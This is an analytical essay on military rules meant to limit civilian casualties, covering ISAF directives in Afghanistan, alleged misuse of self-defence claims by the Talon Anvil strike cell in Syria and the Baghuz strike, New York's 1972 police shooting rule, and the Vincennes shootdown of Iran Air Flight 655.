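ISAF had set up a Civilian Casualty Tracking Cell in 2008 to collect reports of such incidents. *Recounting the Dead*, an academic analysis of casualties caused by ISAF, reports that the cell's successor from 2011 also fed lessons into units' pre-deployment training. It also quotes McChrystal's remark that his forces had "shot an amazing number of people", none of whom, as far as he knew, had proved to be a threat. A headquarters that collects every report can notice a recurring mistake that a single unit might see as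 bad luck.

Senior officers also responded to individual incidents. The day after an air strike near Kunduz in September 2009, McChrystal went to the site and met victims. In February 2010 an air strike in Uruzgan province killed 32 civilians. ISAF investigated, published a redacted version of its findings and disciplined those involved, according to the *Annual Report on Protection of Civilians in Armed Conflict 2010* (2011) by the UN mission (UNAMA) and the Afghanistan Independent Human Rights Commission (AIHRC).

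Other reviews were less thorough. UNAMA complained that the tracking cell was slow to answer its questions. Eleven air attacks in 2010 each killed five or more civilians, and UNAMA and AIHRC knew of ISAF investigations into only six of them. At least one of the six went no further than an initial assessment, and ISAF often withheld the results from Afghan officials.

A review that begins only when someone reports a civilian death also misses careless strikes that happen to hit empty houses. General John Allen closed that gap on paper in a later directive, released by ISAF (2011), in which he told commanders to investigate apparent breaches whether or not civilians had been harmed. The Pentagon's civilian harm programme, begun in 2022, took up tracking and investigation across the whole department.

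### Civilian deaths before and after

The UN counts cover "pro-government forces", which means Afghan soldiers and police as well as foreign troops. The last row is the difference between the first two.

| Civilian deaths caused by pro-government forces | 2008 | 2009 | 2010 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All causes | 828 | 596 | 440 |
| Air strikes | 552 | 359 | 171 |
| Everything else | 276 | 237 | 269 |

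Pro-government forces killed 388 fewer civilians in 2010 than in 2008, and air strikes account for 381 of that drop. Deaths from night raids, checkpoint shootings and other ground action hardly changed overall. McChrystal had restricted air strikes most, so this is good evidence that the restrictions worked. Less fighting cannot explain the drop, because pro-government forces grew by 107,000 in 2010 and carried out more air strikes, while the number of civilians killed by the Taliban and other insurgents rose from 1,160 in 2008 to 2,080 in 2010.

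The annual totals make a poor before-and-after test, though, because the directive took effect halfway through 2009. Two large incidents, Farah in May before the directive and Kunduz in September after it, also account for 138 of that year's 359 air strike deaths. UNAMA warned that it might be missing cases, and it could not reliably separate foreign from Afghan responsibility.

Other developments in the same period could each have saved lives without the July directive, so the directive's share of the fall is unknown. McChrystal commanded both ISAF and the separate American force, which made it easier to apply one standard. President Hamid Karzai kept up public pressure over civilian deaths. ISAF issued new procedures for night raids and for "escalation of force" incidents, in which troops shoot at a driver who fails to stop. Around Kandahar in 2010, forces consulted local communities more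 and planned more of their attacks in advance. UNAMA and AIHRC thought both changes had helped.

The shootings of drivers show how hard it is to measure the effect of a single rule. UNAMA and AIHRC recorded an average of 7.5 incidents a month in January and February 2010, before the new procedures, and 3.2 a month afterwards. These averages amount to 47 incidents for the year, but the same report gives a total of 54. Two months is also a short baseline. Deaths in these incidents rose by 15 per cent over the year, to 45.

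The US military commissioned a study of the problem from Sarah Sewall of Harvard and Larry Lewis of US Joint Forces Command. According to The Nation (2013), which obtained a document on the subject, the command issued its series of directives after three incidents with many civilian deaths, and Sewall and Lewis judged the directives less effective than they should have been. This can be consistent with the UN counts, since an order can prevent many deaths even if troops apply it unevenly. UNAMA and AIHRC also doubted that units implemented the directives consistently.

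The released version of the Joint Civilian Casualty Study's *Reducing and Mitigating Civilian Casualties* shows that Sewall and Lewis finished before General David Petraeus replaced McChrystal in July 2010. Their verdict therefore does not cover Petraeus's changes, though he asked the team to return and assess them. Large parts of the study remain secret, and *Tackling Tough Choices* (2016), by Harvard Law School's International Human Rights Clinic, points out that outsiders cannot fully assess the support for conclusions in Pentagon studies released only in part.

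### Lower commands made the rule stricter

Petraeus reviewed the directives when he took over. In a 2016 article that the ICRC reproduces, he and Christopher Kolenda, a former US officer, wrote that he had found them generally sound, but that some commanders below him had added their own restrictions. He believed these made it harder to protect soldiers in difficult situations and increased the risk of missing chances to attack the enemy.

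His new directive of 1 August 2010 did forbid this. The released text in ISAF's *Gen. Petraeus updates guidance on use of force* (2010) reads: "Subordinate commanders are not authorized to further restrict this guidance without my approval." The Associated Press (2010) took this to imply that some lower-level commanders had misinterpreted McChrystal and tightened the rules in their areas more than necessary.

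Neither Petraeus's article nor the released directive lists the extra restrictions, but they could accumulate as each level of command adds its own. In a hypothetical case, the theatre commander allows a strike on a house if troops have no other way out. The brigade adds that a battalion commander must approve it, and the battalion adds that the patrol must be able to see each gunman. Every commander answers for breaches by the units below, so each has a reason to make the rules stricter. A patrol pinned down behind a wall may then be unable to meet all the conditions.

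Soldiers can also restrict themselves. American officials said that some troops had avoided calling for air power even when it was appropriate, according to a Reuters story in APA's *Petraeus clarifies rules on Afghan air strikes*. Petraeus could order his commanders to stop adding rules, but self-restriction is much harder to end by order because a lieutenant may still worry about an investigation.

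The revised rules were still stricter than the law. Military officials acknowledged that most of the revision repeated McChrystal's rules, according to Stars and Stripes' *New clarified rules issued for Afghan fight*. Before firing, the approving commander had to determine that no civilians were present. If he could not assess the risk, he could fire only under one of two secret conditions concerning danger to ISAF and Afghan forces. The legal rule of proportionality, by contrast, permits an attack in which the commander expects some civilian harm.

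UNAMA and AIHRC nevertheless thought that the new directive made air strikes easier. Air strikes killed 69 civilians in the first half of 2010 and 102 in the second. The two organizations linked the increase to much heavier use of aircraft. It is unclear whether Petraeus's wording contributed.

### Ganjgal

On 8 September 2009, two months after McChrystal issued his directive, Afghan troops and their American trainers walked into an ambush at Ganjgal, a village in Kunar province near the Pakistani border, where they had come to meet the elders. The trainers radioed for artillery and air support, but officers in a US Army battalion's operations centre refused or delayed much of it. Helicopters took more than an hour to arrive. The ambush killed three Marines, a Navy medic and several Afghan soldiers, and an American army sergeant died of his wounds the following month.

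Jonathan Landay, a McClatchy reporter with the column, wrote that commanders had cited the new rules on civilian casualties when they rejected calls for artillery, although the men under fire had told them the targets were not near the village.

The military inquiry, whose summary became public in February 2010, instead blamed "negligent" leadership in the operations centre. Senior officers were absent, and those on duty did not grasp how serious the fight was or act decisively to get help. Two army officers received reprimands.

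Landay's report and the inquiry's finding are compatible. McChrystal's directive had an exception for troops with no other way to counter a threat, and the trainers had a strong claim to it. An officer who did not understand the fight might have followed the general restriction instead because refusing seemed safer. But the military had an interest in blaming a few officers rather than its commander's policy, and the public summary does not show how much the directive influenced each refusal.

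### Did restraint cost soldiers' lives?

Some troops complained that the rules restricted them too much, and critics in Congress said the rules put American forces at unnecessary risk. Their objection has a serious moral argument behind it. A government that sends soldiers into a firefight owes them the support the law allows. If a general forbids a lawful strike on a house, he moves some of the danger from the civilians inside to the soldiers outside, who have no say in the decision.

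McChrystal had accepted the short-term risk, so his defenders pointed to longer-term results. War on the Rocks' *Civilian Lives and the Fate of Campaigns* reports that the normalised rate of troop deaths in ground engagements was 7 per cent lower in 2012 than in 2006, before the first tactical directive. American deaths rose sharply from 2009, but the article gives the troop surge as the likeliest explanation, because newly arrived units were fighting their way into Taliban strongholds. Petraeus and Kolenda report that between 2010 and 2012 civilian casualties caused by ISAF fell by 41 per cent while American losses in ground engagements fell by 22 per cent. The Open Society Foundations' *The Enduring Toll of Civilian Harm* finds no empirical evidence that protecting civilians put US forces at great risk.

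These figures make it unlikely that the stricter rules caused a large and lasting increase in danger to soldiers. They don't rule out an increase in 2009 and 2010, because the surge and the stricter rules arrived together and the comparison between 2006 and 2012 skips the disputed years. A national average also can't show what happened to a particular patrol that asked for artillery and did not get it. Petraeus and Kolenda, who produced the second set of figures, had a stake in the answer, since Petraeus had run the policy and Kolenda had written a report on civilian harm for the Open Society Foundations. Even Petraeus thought the restrictions added lower down the chain of command had made it harder to protect soldiers. The evidence supports McChrystal's rule better than it supports the extra caution that developed around it.

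### New York's shooting rule

A police department can count shots more easily than an army can. In August 1972 the New York City Police Department adopted a firearms rule stricter than state law. It banned warning shots and restricted when officers could shoot at fleeing suspects or moving cars. The department also created a Firearms Discharge Review Board of senior officials to examine reported shootings, and the board's findings could lead to discipline or retraining.

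James Fyfe, a New York police lieutenant who became a criminologist, studied the change in *Administrative Interventions on Police Shooting Discretion* (1979). He used the department's records of reported shots and serious assaults on officers from 1971 to 1975, which covered roughly 20 months before the rule and 40 months after it. The number of officers who fired in an average week fell from 18.4 to 12.9, about 30 per cent. Shots at fleeing suspects fell more sharply than shots in defence of life. Deaths and serious injuries among officers did not rise.

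A general decline in crime alone can't easily explain that pattern, because the sharpest fall came in the kind of shooting the rule restricted. But Fyfe had no comparison city, and violence against the police was changing in the same years. His data also depended on officers reporting their own shots. After 1972, an officer who had fired a forbidden warning shot had a reason to call it an accident, describe it as self-defence or keep quiet if nobody was hurt. Since the rule and the board began together, the study can't show what either would have done alone.

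### What troops expect a review to punish

Suppose an officer in an operations centre receives 100 requests for fire. In 10 of them a strike would kill civilians, and in another 10 a refusal would lead to a soldier's death. The officer can't tell at first which are which. If headquarters investigates every civilian death but never investigates refusals, refusing whenever in doubt is safest for the officer's career. If it investigates only failures to support troops, approving the strike is safest. If it investigates both, the officer has a reason to find out more about each request before deciding.

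ISAF tracked civilian deaths in Afghanistan, and a bad strike could bring the commanding general to the site and end in discipline. A refused request for fire support attracted little notice unless soldiers died. This difference would help explain why lower commands added restrictions to McChrystal's order. The reprimands after Ganjgal and Petraeus's ban on local additions made excessive caution riskier for commanders, but no published count of refused requests shows whether units responded.

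The Taliban's rules offer a rough comparison from the same war. Their leader, Mullah Omar, issued a code of conduct in July 2009 that told fighters to avoid civilian casualties, and the Taliban updated it in May 2010. UNAMA and AIHRC saw no concerted effort to implement the updated code or to act against those who disobeyed it, and civilian deaths caused by insurgents rose by 28 per cent in 2010. The comparison is limited because the Taliban were also assassinating civilians deliberately, and their leaders may never have meant the code to stop that.

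Some soldiers may have held fire out of fear of punishment, and others because they were convinced by McChrystal's reasoning when he asked for a "cultural shift". But persuasion alone does not easily explain why officers made his order stricter than he had written it.

Practice can also become looser than the rules when an exception is rarely checked. Both generals still allowed force in self-defence, which depends on what troops under pressure believe about a threat. The Harvard Law School International Human Rights Clinic found that mistaken judgements of hostile intent probably caused avoidable civilian deaths in Afghanistan and Iraq. A unit that learns that reviewers rarely question claims of self-defence can use such claims to get around even the strictest rule on air strikes. Officers later alleged that an American strike cell in Syria did this.

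## Self-defence as a route around approval: the Syria strike cell, 2014–2019

In 2014 the United States and its allies began bombing Islamic State (IS), the armed group that had seized large parts of Iraq and Syria. The campaign, called Operation Inherent Resolve, had detailed rules for approving air strikes, but troops could bypass many of them in self-defence, as in Afghanistan. Former members of the American task force in Syria allege that its secret strike unit, Talon Anvil, claimed self-defence for nearly every strike, even when the target was miles from any fighting.

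Most public information about the unit comes from 2021 New York Times articles, reproduced in The Pulitzer Prizes' *Finalist*. The rules of engagement remain classified, so descriptions of what they allowed come mainly from officers who spoke to the newspaper.

### Two routes to a strike

Talon Anvil was a strike cell, a small team that watches drone video, picks targets and directs aircraft from an operations room. Before an offensive strike, the approving officer had to be reasonably certain that the target served the enemy and had to judge whether the expected civilian harm was proportionate. Estimated civilian casualties could not exceed a preset number, and the last step was a legal review.

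For strikes planned well in advance, analysts might film a site for weeks and use a computer model to estimate casualties. Most strikes were "dynamic", meaning a cell found the target and attacked it within minutes or hours. The same requirements applied to these strikes, but a cell in a hurry might estimate the harm from a quick look at a video feed.

Self-defence strikes skipped much of this, because a unit about to be overrun can't wait for hours of surveillance. Troops could call in aircraft directly, without waiting for lawyers and analysts, if they or allied forces faced an imminent threat.

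The exception changed who had to approve an attack and what they checked first, but it did not suspend the law of war. Lizaveta Tarasevich, a legal researcher, argues in Völkerrechtsblog's *Self-Defense or Self-Excuse?* (2021) that "soldier self-defence" has no agreed legal source or limits. She also finds it hard to think of a wartime attack that it would make lawful but the law of war would not already allow. If she is right, calling an attack on enemy fighters self-defence does almost nothing to make it lawful.

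The ordinary approval process was slow at the start of the campaign. According to a RAND Corporation report cited by the Times, 74 per cent of flights returned without dropping a weapon. Commanders responded by openly changing the written rule. At first, only a four-star general at US Central Command could approve a strike that might cause significant civilian casualties. In 2015 that power went to the task force commander, who passed it to one-star generals in Baghdad and Erbil. A year later Lieutenant General Stephen Townsend gave it to colonels, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine. A coalition spokesman called the first delegation "incremental", according to the magazine's *Changing the Rules of Engagement*. When the coalition changed its procedures in Iraq, a spokesman quoted by The Cipher Brief said that every strike still had to meet the same standard.

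In Syria, the decision was made at an even lower level. Talon Anvil belonged to Task Force 9, a classified special operations unit that oversaw the ground offensive. A senior official told the Times that approval there effectively fell to the senior enlisted soldier on shift, usually a sergeant first class or master sergeant from the army's Delta Force.

### How the exception replaced the rule

Even with this authority, the cell had to gather intelligence before an offensive strike, which often meant flying drones over the target for hours. Its operators were under heavy pressure to protect allied troops and keep the offensive moving. A former task force member said that in early 2017 the operators began to speed up strikes by calling them self-defence.

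The cell could use the exception as written, because it already covered more than incoming fire. Troops could also act against anyone who showed "hostile intent", which a former officer said could in some cases include a car driving miles from friendly forces. The exception also protected allied Syrian militias, so there was usually someone to defend while the militias were on the offensive. The remaining limit was the word "imminent". Another former member said the cell reasoned that if the rules allowed an attack on a target at the front, they should also allow one on the same type of target 100 miles away, since it might be at the front one day.

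Suppose a cell finds 100 possible targets in a week. In 20 cases, IS fighters are shooting at allied troops. In another 30, armed men are driving towards the front. The other 50 are buildings and parked vehicles far behind it. If "imminent" means that an attack has begun, 20 strikes can take the fast route and 80 need the full checks. If it includes fighters on their way to the front, 50 can take the fast route. If it includes anything that could eventually contribute to the battle, all 100 can. The text is the same under all three readings, and the people who interpret it save time by reading it broadly.

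A broad reading of self-defence is sometimes reasonable, because a car bomb several miles away can reach an allied position in minutes, and troops who wait until they see it may die. That argument is much harder to make for a strike on a building.

Two officers who knew the classified rules said they contained a warning against using self-defence to avoid the stricter rules for offensive strikes. To enforce that warning, somebody outside the cell would have had to compare each claimed threat with the video and act when they didn't match. But the unit that called in a strike usually assessed it too.

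### The allegations about Talon Anvil

The cell worked around the clock, at times with fewer than 20 people. The Times relied on descriptions of top secret reports and on interviews with current and former personnel, most of them anonymous. Four were military officials from different parts of the war effort who had each dealt with the cell on hundreds of strikes. Their separate positions make a shared grudge less likely, but outsiders can't check their accounts against the logs or video.

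Two former task force members said the cell claimed self-defence for nearly every strike. An Air Force officer who reviewed the strikes put the share at about 80 per cent for Task Force 9 as a whole by late 2018. The two accounts are compatible, because the task force had a second cell that hunted IS leaders with the CIA and often tracked a target for days. A high share doesn't prove abuse, since the force was supporting troops in battle, but it is more suspicious if many targets were far from the fighting, as the former members alleged.

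A former Air Force intelligence officer, who described several strikes in detail, said the cell killed three unarmed men carrying canvas bags in an olive grove near Manbij in the autumn of 2016. Another source gave a later date for the cell's turn to self-defence, so either the cell was already claiming self-defence by then or it carried out this strike on some other basis.

In March 2017 the same officer's team was watching drone video of Karama, a farming town. The cell told the team that all civilians had left and said it wanted to use up the drone's weapons. It had a tip that one building was an IS training centre, and the drone's sensors had picked up a possible enemy phone or radio somewhere in the neighbourhood. Without waiting for confirmation, the cell ordered a self-defence strike with a 500-pound bomb. The analysts saw women and children stagger out. They counted 23 people dead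 or badly wounded and 30 lightly wounded, most of them probably civilians. A special operations official told the Times that strikes on the town had killed 16 fighters and no civilians. In 2019 the coalition acknowledged that one man had been wounded, at coordinates a block away. No outside group has investigated the strike.

People who worked with the cell raised concerns in several ways:

- Pilots sometimes refused to drop bombs on questionable targets in crowded areas, and some of the cell's own members refused to take part in strikes.
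- CIA officers complained to the Pentagon's inspector general. A former task force officer who read the resulting report said they alleged about 10 strikes in which the task force knew civilians would die. He said the report found all of them legal.
- Air Force lawyers in Qatar kept a spreadsheet comparing the task force's self-defence claims with drone footage. An officer who saw it said the task force appeared to have added details, such as a man with a gun, that the footage did not show. Officers there did not think they had enough evidence to press the matter.

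The intelligence officer and a former task force member also said the cell had begun turning drone cameras away just before impact. If so, the cell was removing the best way to check its claims.

Larry Lewis, who had co-written the earlier study of civilian casualties in Afghanistan, saw the Pentagon's classified data for Syria. He said the civilian casualty rate rose every year the cell operated and was 10 times that of similar operations in Afghanistan. Fighting in cities such as Raqqa could explain some of the difference, and the rate also includes strikes by other units.

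Several current and former senior special operations officers denied any widespread pattern of reckless strikes. One senior official conceded that the cell's broad authority had sometimes led to bad strikes but said these were rare and that commanders removed people who showed poor judgement. Townsend strongly rejected the claim that he had not taken civilian deaths seriously, and blamed any casualties on "the misfortunes of war". One of the critics from the task force also said the vast majority of strikes killed only enemy fighters.

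### Baghuz, 18 March 2019

By March 2019, Syrian militias and coalition aircraft had trapped the last IS fighters, along with large numbers of women and children, in a camp beside the Euphrates near Baghuz. Before dawn on 18 March the fighters counterattacked. By mid-morning the coalition's drones had used all their missiles. At about 10 a.m., according to Central Command, the militias reported they were in danger of being overrun and asked for an air strike.

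The American ground force commander, a special forces officer, was relying on a drone with a standard-definition camera. A task force officer said he saw no civilians in the picture. He ordered the strike, and the log recorded it as self-defence. An F-15E dropped a 500-pound bomb. Five minutes later, as people fled, it dropped two 2,000-pound bombs on them.

A second drone with a high-definition camera was filming the same ground for the air operations centre in Qatar. People who viewed its footage told the Times that two or three armed men were walking near a crowd and did not appear to be fighting. The analysts in Qatar did not know a strike was coming. After the first bomb, one asked in the chat who had dropped it, and another replied, "We just dropped on 50 women and children." Central Command said the task force did not know the high-definition drone was there.

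Baghuz is therefore a weaker example of stretching "imminent" than the olive grove. IS had attacked that morning, and allied troops had asked for help. But the people with the clearest view had no part in the decision, partly because it was made quickly and partly because the task force often kept its actions secret from its own partners.

| Count of the dead | Total | Fighters | Civilians | Undetermined |
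|---|---|---|---|---|
| First damage assessment, March 2019 | about 70 | not given | not given | not given |
| Task force report, May 2019 | not given | not given | 4 | not given |
| Central Command, November 2021 | 80 | 16 | 4 | 60 |
| Army-led review, May 2022 | 56 | 52 | 4 | none given |

Central Command first acknowledged the strike after the newspaper sent it the findings, in a statement reproduced in Just Security's *Centcom’s Full Statement on Baghuz Strike*. Central Command said the status of 60 of the dead was unclear, partly because women and children in IS sometimes took up arms. If all 60 were civilians, the strike killed 64 civilians. Additional Protocol I, which the United States has not ratified, requires attackers to treat a person as a civilian in case of doubt.

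The 2022 figures, which include 15 wounded civilians, come from PBS's *Pentagon press secretary John Kirby holds news briefing*. All the civilians counted, dead or wounded, were women or children. One child was also among the dead counted as enemies. Human Rights Watch criticised "an overly elastic definition of combatants". The published summary of the review does not explain why the number counted as fighters more than tripled or why the total fell by 24.

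### The lawyer's complaint

Lieutenant Colonel Dean Korsak, an Air Force lawyer in the Qatar centre, ordered the units to preserve their video and reported a possible war crime to his superiors. Pentagon rules required officers to report any "possible, suspected or alleged" violation of the law of war to senior leaders and criminal investigators. Korsak later said his commanders took no action. An Air Force investigator told him that the service's criminal investigators usually looked into civilian casualties only if media attention or a public outcry seemed likely.

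In August 2019 Korsak complained to the inspector general. Gene Tate, an evaluator there, said his team found the allegation "extremely credible" but could not get its supervisors to alert the authorities. The office's 2021 report on civilian casualties did not mention Baghuz, and Tate said the office had forced him out after he criticised its leaders. A spokeswoman disputed his account, saying the office had told Central Command about the allegation soon after the complaint and had told criminal investigators in October 2020. Korsak eventually wrote to the Senate Armed Services Committee, alleging that a unit had deliberately entered false details in strike logs.

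The reporting rule applied to possible violations, so Korsak did not need to know the commander's state of mind before using it. In Duke University's *The law, the Baghuz airstrike, and accusations of a possible “war crime”*, Charles Dunlap, a retired Air Force general and lawyer, questions the immediate talk of war crimes and asks whether someone should first make a preliminary effort to learn what the soldier was thinking. That is a fair point about guilt, which depends heavily on what a person knew and intended.

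### What the Army-led review found

In November 2021 Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin appointed General Michael Garrett to review the strike. Garrett had run Army Central Command, the army headquarters for the region, until 10 days before the strike, according to Army Times' *Four-star to review 2019 Syria strike that killed dozens of civilians* (2021). His team of 20 examined 124 documents, 25 reports and 29 hours of video.

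Garrett found no violation of the rules of engagement or the law of war. In U.S. Army Forces Command's *Executive Summary* (2022), he wrote that the ground commander had confirmed a hostile act or intent and repeatedly received assurances that no civilians were in the strike areas. Some of the commander's information was wrong "through no fault of his own". As the law requires, Garrett judged him by what he knew at the time. This finding clears the commander but doesn't explain why the Qatar centre's better picture never reached him, though Garrett did recommend improving command systems and reviewing command relationships.

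He also found failures "at multiple levels of command". Units submitted the first casualty review and a formal army investigation late, and nobody completed the steps needed to include the case in reports to Congress. The case was still open more than three years after the strike. He found no evidence that anyone meant to hide it, and agreed with an earlier decision to close Korsak's complaint as unsubstantiated.

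Garrett rejected the newspaper's allegations only for the strikes of 18 March, so his public summary does not settle whether the task force misused self-defence on other days. It also does not mention the 80 per cent figure. The full review remained classified, and CIVIC (2022), which works to protect civilians in war, called for its release. Tate asked why nobody had acted if the same mistakes had gone on for years, according to *US Military Clears Itself of Blame in Syria Strike* (2022).

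The Pentagon held no individual accountable, though its press secretary, Kirby, said Defense Secretary Austin was holding the department accountable. In the U.S. Department of Defense's *Timely and Thorough Assessments of Reported Civilian Harm Incidents* (2022), Austin told commanders to meet their deadlines and made the next higher headquarters responsible for following up on overdue reviews. Reviewers who lacked the information to reach a conclusion were to lean towards investigating further. Austin also ordered that the lessons be included in the civilian harm programme he had ordered that January.

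### The casualty files

After information requests and lawsuits, the Times obtained 1,311 of at least 2,866 military assessments of reported civilian casualties. They cover strikes in Iraq and Syria from September 2014 to January 2018, before Baghuz, and include many units besides Talon Anvil. The newspaper found that Task Force 9 was implicated in nearly one in five of the coalition's civilian casualty incidents.

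Assessors judged 216 of the reports "credible", meaning that a strike had more likely than not harmed civilians. Across all 1,311 cases, investigators visited only one site and interviewed witnesses or survivors in only two cases. No file recorded a finding of wrongdoing or disciplinary action, although one mentioned a possible violation of the rules of engagement. Assessors recommended a full investigation in fewer than 12 per cent of the credible cases. Commanders may have removed people without recording it in these files, as the senior official's account suggests.

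Assessors relied mainly on video, and often had very little of it. After a strike in Mosul in January 2017, they rejected a report of civilian deaths partly because 82 seconds of footage showed none. In 2020 the Pentagon acknowledged that the strike had killed 16 civilians. In Tokhar, Syria, the military estimated that a 2016 strike had killed between 7 and 24 civilians, but reporters who interviewed survivors counted more than 120.

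These files do not show that the self-defence route was deadlier than the ordinary one. A March 2016 strike in Mosul followed weeks of surveillance and several levels of vetting. Officials saw 10 children near the target but decided they were only passing through. A US aid agency representative objected that the children probably lived there, but the officials overruled her. The strike killed a family of 21 at dinner. At the sites the reporters visited, civilians were misidentified as often in planned strikes as in hurried ones. Those sites were not a random sample, and there is no public data comparing civilian deaths per strike for the two routes.

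Captain Bill Urban, Central Command's spokesman, replied that investigators could not always reach a site or interview people in hostile territory. He said that IS fighters hid among civilians and that an honest mistake based on the best available information was not in itself grounds for discipline. General Joseph Votel, who had led Central Command, called the system imperfect and said the ability to check on the ground after a strike was "extraordinarily limited".

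Urban is right about the law. But investigators rarely spoke to anyone who was there, so the finding of no wrongdoing in 1,311 cases is weak evidence that all the mistakes were honest. Danger on the ground also cannot explain errors made at a desk. Assessors dismissed a report of more than 30 deaths in Siha, a Mosul neighbourhood, because they could not find the place. Reporters located it on Google Maps under a slightly different spelling. At Baghuz, civilian observers reached the bodies the day after the strike. Satellite images taken three days later suggest that someone had bulldozed the site, which was by then under coalition control.

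## Decisions in seconds: the Vincennes and the Patriot batteries

The strike cell in Syria could have watched many of its targets for longer before attacking, but the crew of a ship or an air defence battery under missile attack does not have that choice. If a ship's radar detects a missile 25 kilometres away, flying straight at the ship at 300 metres a second, a little below the speed of sound, the crew has about 83 seconds to identify it, decide to fire and get an interceptor to it.

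### Where the 83 seconds go

Most of that time is not available for the decision. If the crew wants to destroy the missile at least 5 kilometres from the ship, it must do so within 67 seconds. An interceptor that averages 600 metres a second needs just over 8 seconds to travel that distance, so it must launch by second 58. If it takes 20 seconds to establish a steady track, check its identity and prepare a launcher, 38 seconds remain for the decision.

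A cautious captain also wants time for a second shot. If the crew needs five seconds to see whether the first interceptor missed, they have to launch it about 20 seconds earlier, which leaves 18 seconds to decide. If ten missiles arrive together, an officer has less than two seconds to consider each one. A missile three times as fast would arrive in 28 seconds, and with the same preparation time the crew could not stop it at 5 kilometres even if they spent no time deciding.

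A force that expects such attacks has to make much of the decision in advance. Its commanders choose whether the system needs approval to fire or fires unless someone stops it. They draw zones and corridors so that crews know where to expect friendly aircraft, and decide which speeds, heights and radio replies count as signs of an enemy. They may have hours or months to make these choices, and the operator is mostly applying them by the time a missile appears on the screen.

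*Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017) describes two modes of human control in Patriot, the US Army's main air and missile defence system. Hawley is an engineering psychologist at the Army Research Laboratory with more than 35 years' experience of such systems. In semi-automatic mode, Patriot will not fire until an operator authorises it (a human in the loop). In automatic mode, it fires unless the operator halts the engagement (a human on the loop). Directive 3000.09 exempts supervised defences of this kind from its senior review.

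### The Vincennes, 3 July 1988

The cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Persian Gulf on 3 July 1988, killing all 290 people aboard. The Airbus was on a scheduled flight to Dubai from Bandar Abbas, an Iranian airport that civilian and military aircraft shared. Iran and Iraq were at war and attacking merchant ships, and the US Navy was escorting tankers. The Vincennes carried Aegis, a combat system that combines long-range radar, computers and missiles.

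The U.S. Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988) sets out the rules that applied to Will Rogers, the captain of the *Vincennes*. A crew had to identify an aircraft positively before declaring it hostile and firing, unless the aircraft committed a hostile act or showed hostile intent. Captains did not have to wait to be shot at, and one order read, "We do not want, nor intend, to absorb a first attack." Crews were to warn an approaching aircraft by radio and, if it did not reply, by other means such as flares, searchlights or locking on with the radar that guides the ship's missiles.

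Another instruction required crews to label every aircraft coming from Iran "unknown assumed enemy". Flight 655 therefore received that label before anyone knew more about it than where it had taken off.

When Iran Air Flight 655 took off, the Vincennes had been firing at Iranian gunboats for about four minutes. Investigators compared the sensor data on the ship's tapes with what the crew remembered. The table gives times in Iranian local time and distances in nautical miles.

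| Time | What the sensors recorded | What the crew did or reported |
|---|---|---|
| 10:17 | A new aircraft 47 miles away, at 900 feet | Began tracking it |
| 10:20 | The aircraft climbing and sending a civilian code | Reported a military code and an Iranian F-14 fighter |
| 10:21 | The aircraft 28 miles away | Told headquarters they would fire at 20 miles unless it turned away |
| 10:22 | The aircraft climbing through 10,000 feet | Held fire at 20 miles and lit it up with guidance radar |
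| 10:23 | The aircraft still climbing, 15 to 16 miles away | Soon afterwards, reported that it was descending |
| 10:24:05 | The aircraft still climbing, about 9 miles away | The captain turned the firing key |
| 10:24:43 | Missiles hit at 13,500 feet, 8 miles away | |

Seven minutes and five seconds passed between detection and the firing order. Rogers knew about the aircraft for roughly four of those minutes, and General George Crist, the head of US Central Command, estimated that Rogers had less than one minute to make the decision.

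The report of an F-14 came from an operator querying the aircraft's transponder, a device that answers a radio signal with a code. He had aimed his query at the area around Bandar Abbas, and it did not follow the aircraft unless he moved it by hand. Atmospheric conditions were carrying radio signals unusually far that morning, so a military aircraft on the ground may have answered instead. The military code appeared only briefly, and the ship's main radar system held only the civilian one.

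The reports of a descent are harder to explain. A petty officer called out falling altitude on the ship's internal circuit while his own console would have shown the aircraft climbing. Three others supported him, though they may not have reached that view independently. The large screens in front of Captain Rogers showed position, course and speed but could not show altitude in real time. The officer advising Rogers on air threats had a read-out in front of him but did not check it. He later said he had "no reason to doubt" the men reporting to him.

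A psychiatrist and a physiologist from the navy suggested that the crew had experienced "scenario fulfillment", in which people who expect an event notice only what fits it. The crew had reason to expect an attack. Intelligence officers had warned of one over the 4 July weekend, Iran had moved F-14s to Bandar Abbas a week earlier, and the ship was already in a gunfight. One of its guns had jammed, and a hard turn at 30 knots had just made the ship heel over.

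The airliner's silence was weak evidence of a threat, although it seemed to confirm one. The Vincennes sent some of its warnings on a military frequency, and the navy's own briefing for arriving ships noted that airliners would not answer on it. Airliners also normally lack equipment to detect a guidance radar. The warnings on the civilian distress frequency did not make clear which aircraft the ship was calling. Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, nevertheless said that the airliner's failure to monitor that frequency and respond was significantly negligent.

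Aegis did not fire by itself. Rogers got permission from headquarters, let the aircraft pass the 20-mile line at which he had said he would shoot, and then turned the key. The system's measurements were accurate, and its designers had never claimed that it could distinguish types of aircraft. People under stress made the error, although a display that hid the altitude made the error easier to make.

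The crew of the frigate USS Sides, about 18 miles to the east, saw the same aircraft and judged it non-hostile only seconds before the launch, according to the Iran Chamber Society's *Shooting Down Iran Air Flight 655 [IR655]*. The Sides was not fighting the gunboats, so its crew had an easier task, but their judgment shows that the available data could support the right conclusion.

### The inquiry and its consequences

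Rear Admiral William Fogarty, a Central Command officer, led the investigation, and Crist and Crowe reviewed it. Central Command was therefore examining its own operation, and Iran did not supply wreckage or flight recorders. But the tapes gave investigators a record that the crew could not alter. The Los Angeles Times' *Key Questions Remain as Iran Air Probe Nears End* recounts that defence officials at first said publicly that the airliner was flying unusually fast at low altitude. The tapes showed an ordinary commercial flight, inside its air corridor and climbing throughout.

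Crist and Crowe both concluded that Rogers had acted correctly on the information he had, but they disagreed about how much the errors in it mattered. Crist thought that the last report of a rapid descent "may have been pivotal", but Crowe doubted that it was decisive. Crowe also argued that the mistaken F-14 report had not been critical, because without it the aircraft would have stayed "unidentified assumed hostile" and Rogers would have had to treat the aircraft the same way.

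Crowe meant this as a defence of the captain, but it is also an argument against the labelling rule. If he was right, an airliner from Bandar Abbas could be in danger of being shot down unless somebody proved within a few minutes that it was harmless. Crist, who approved most of the findings, ordered a correction to the guidance that treated all aircraft from Iran this way.

Crist also criticised how Rogers had reorganised the crew. Rogers had moved an experienced air defence officer to the seat beside him and put an inexperienced one in the post responsible for giving that officer information. This removed a double check, although Crist thought Rogers could not reasonably have foreseen that loss.

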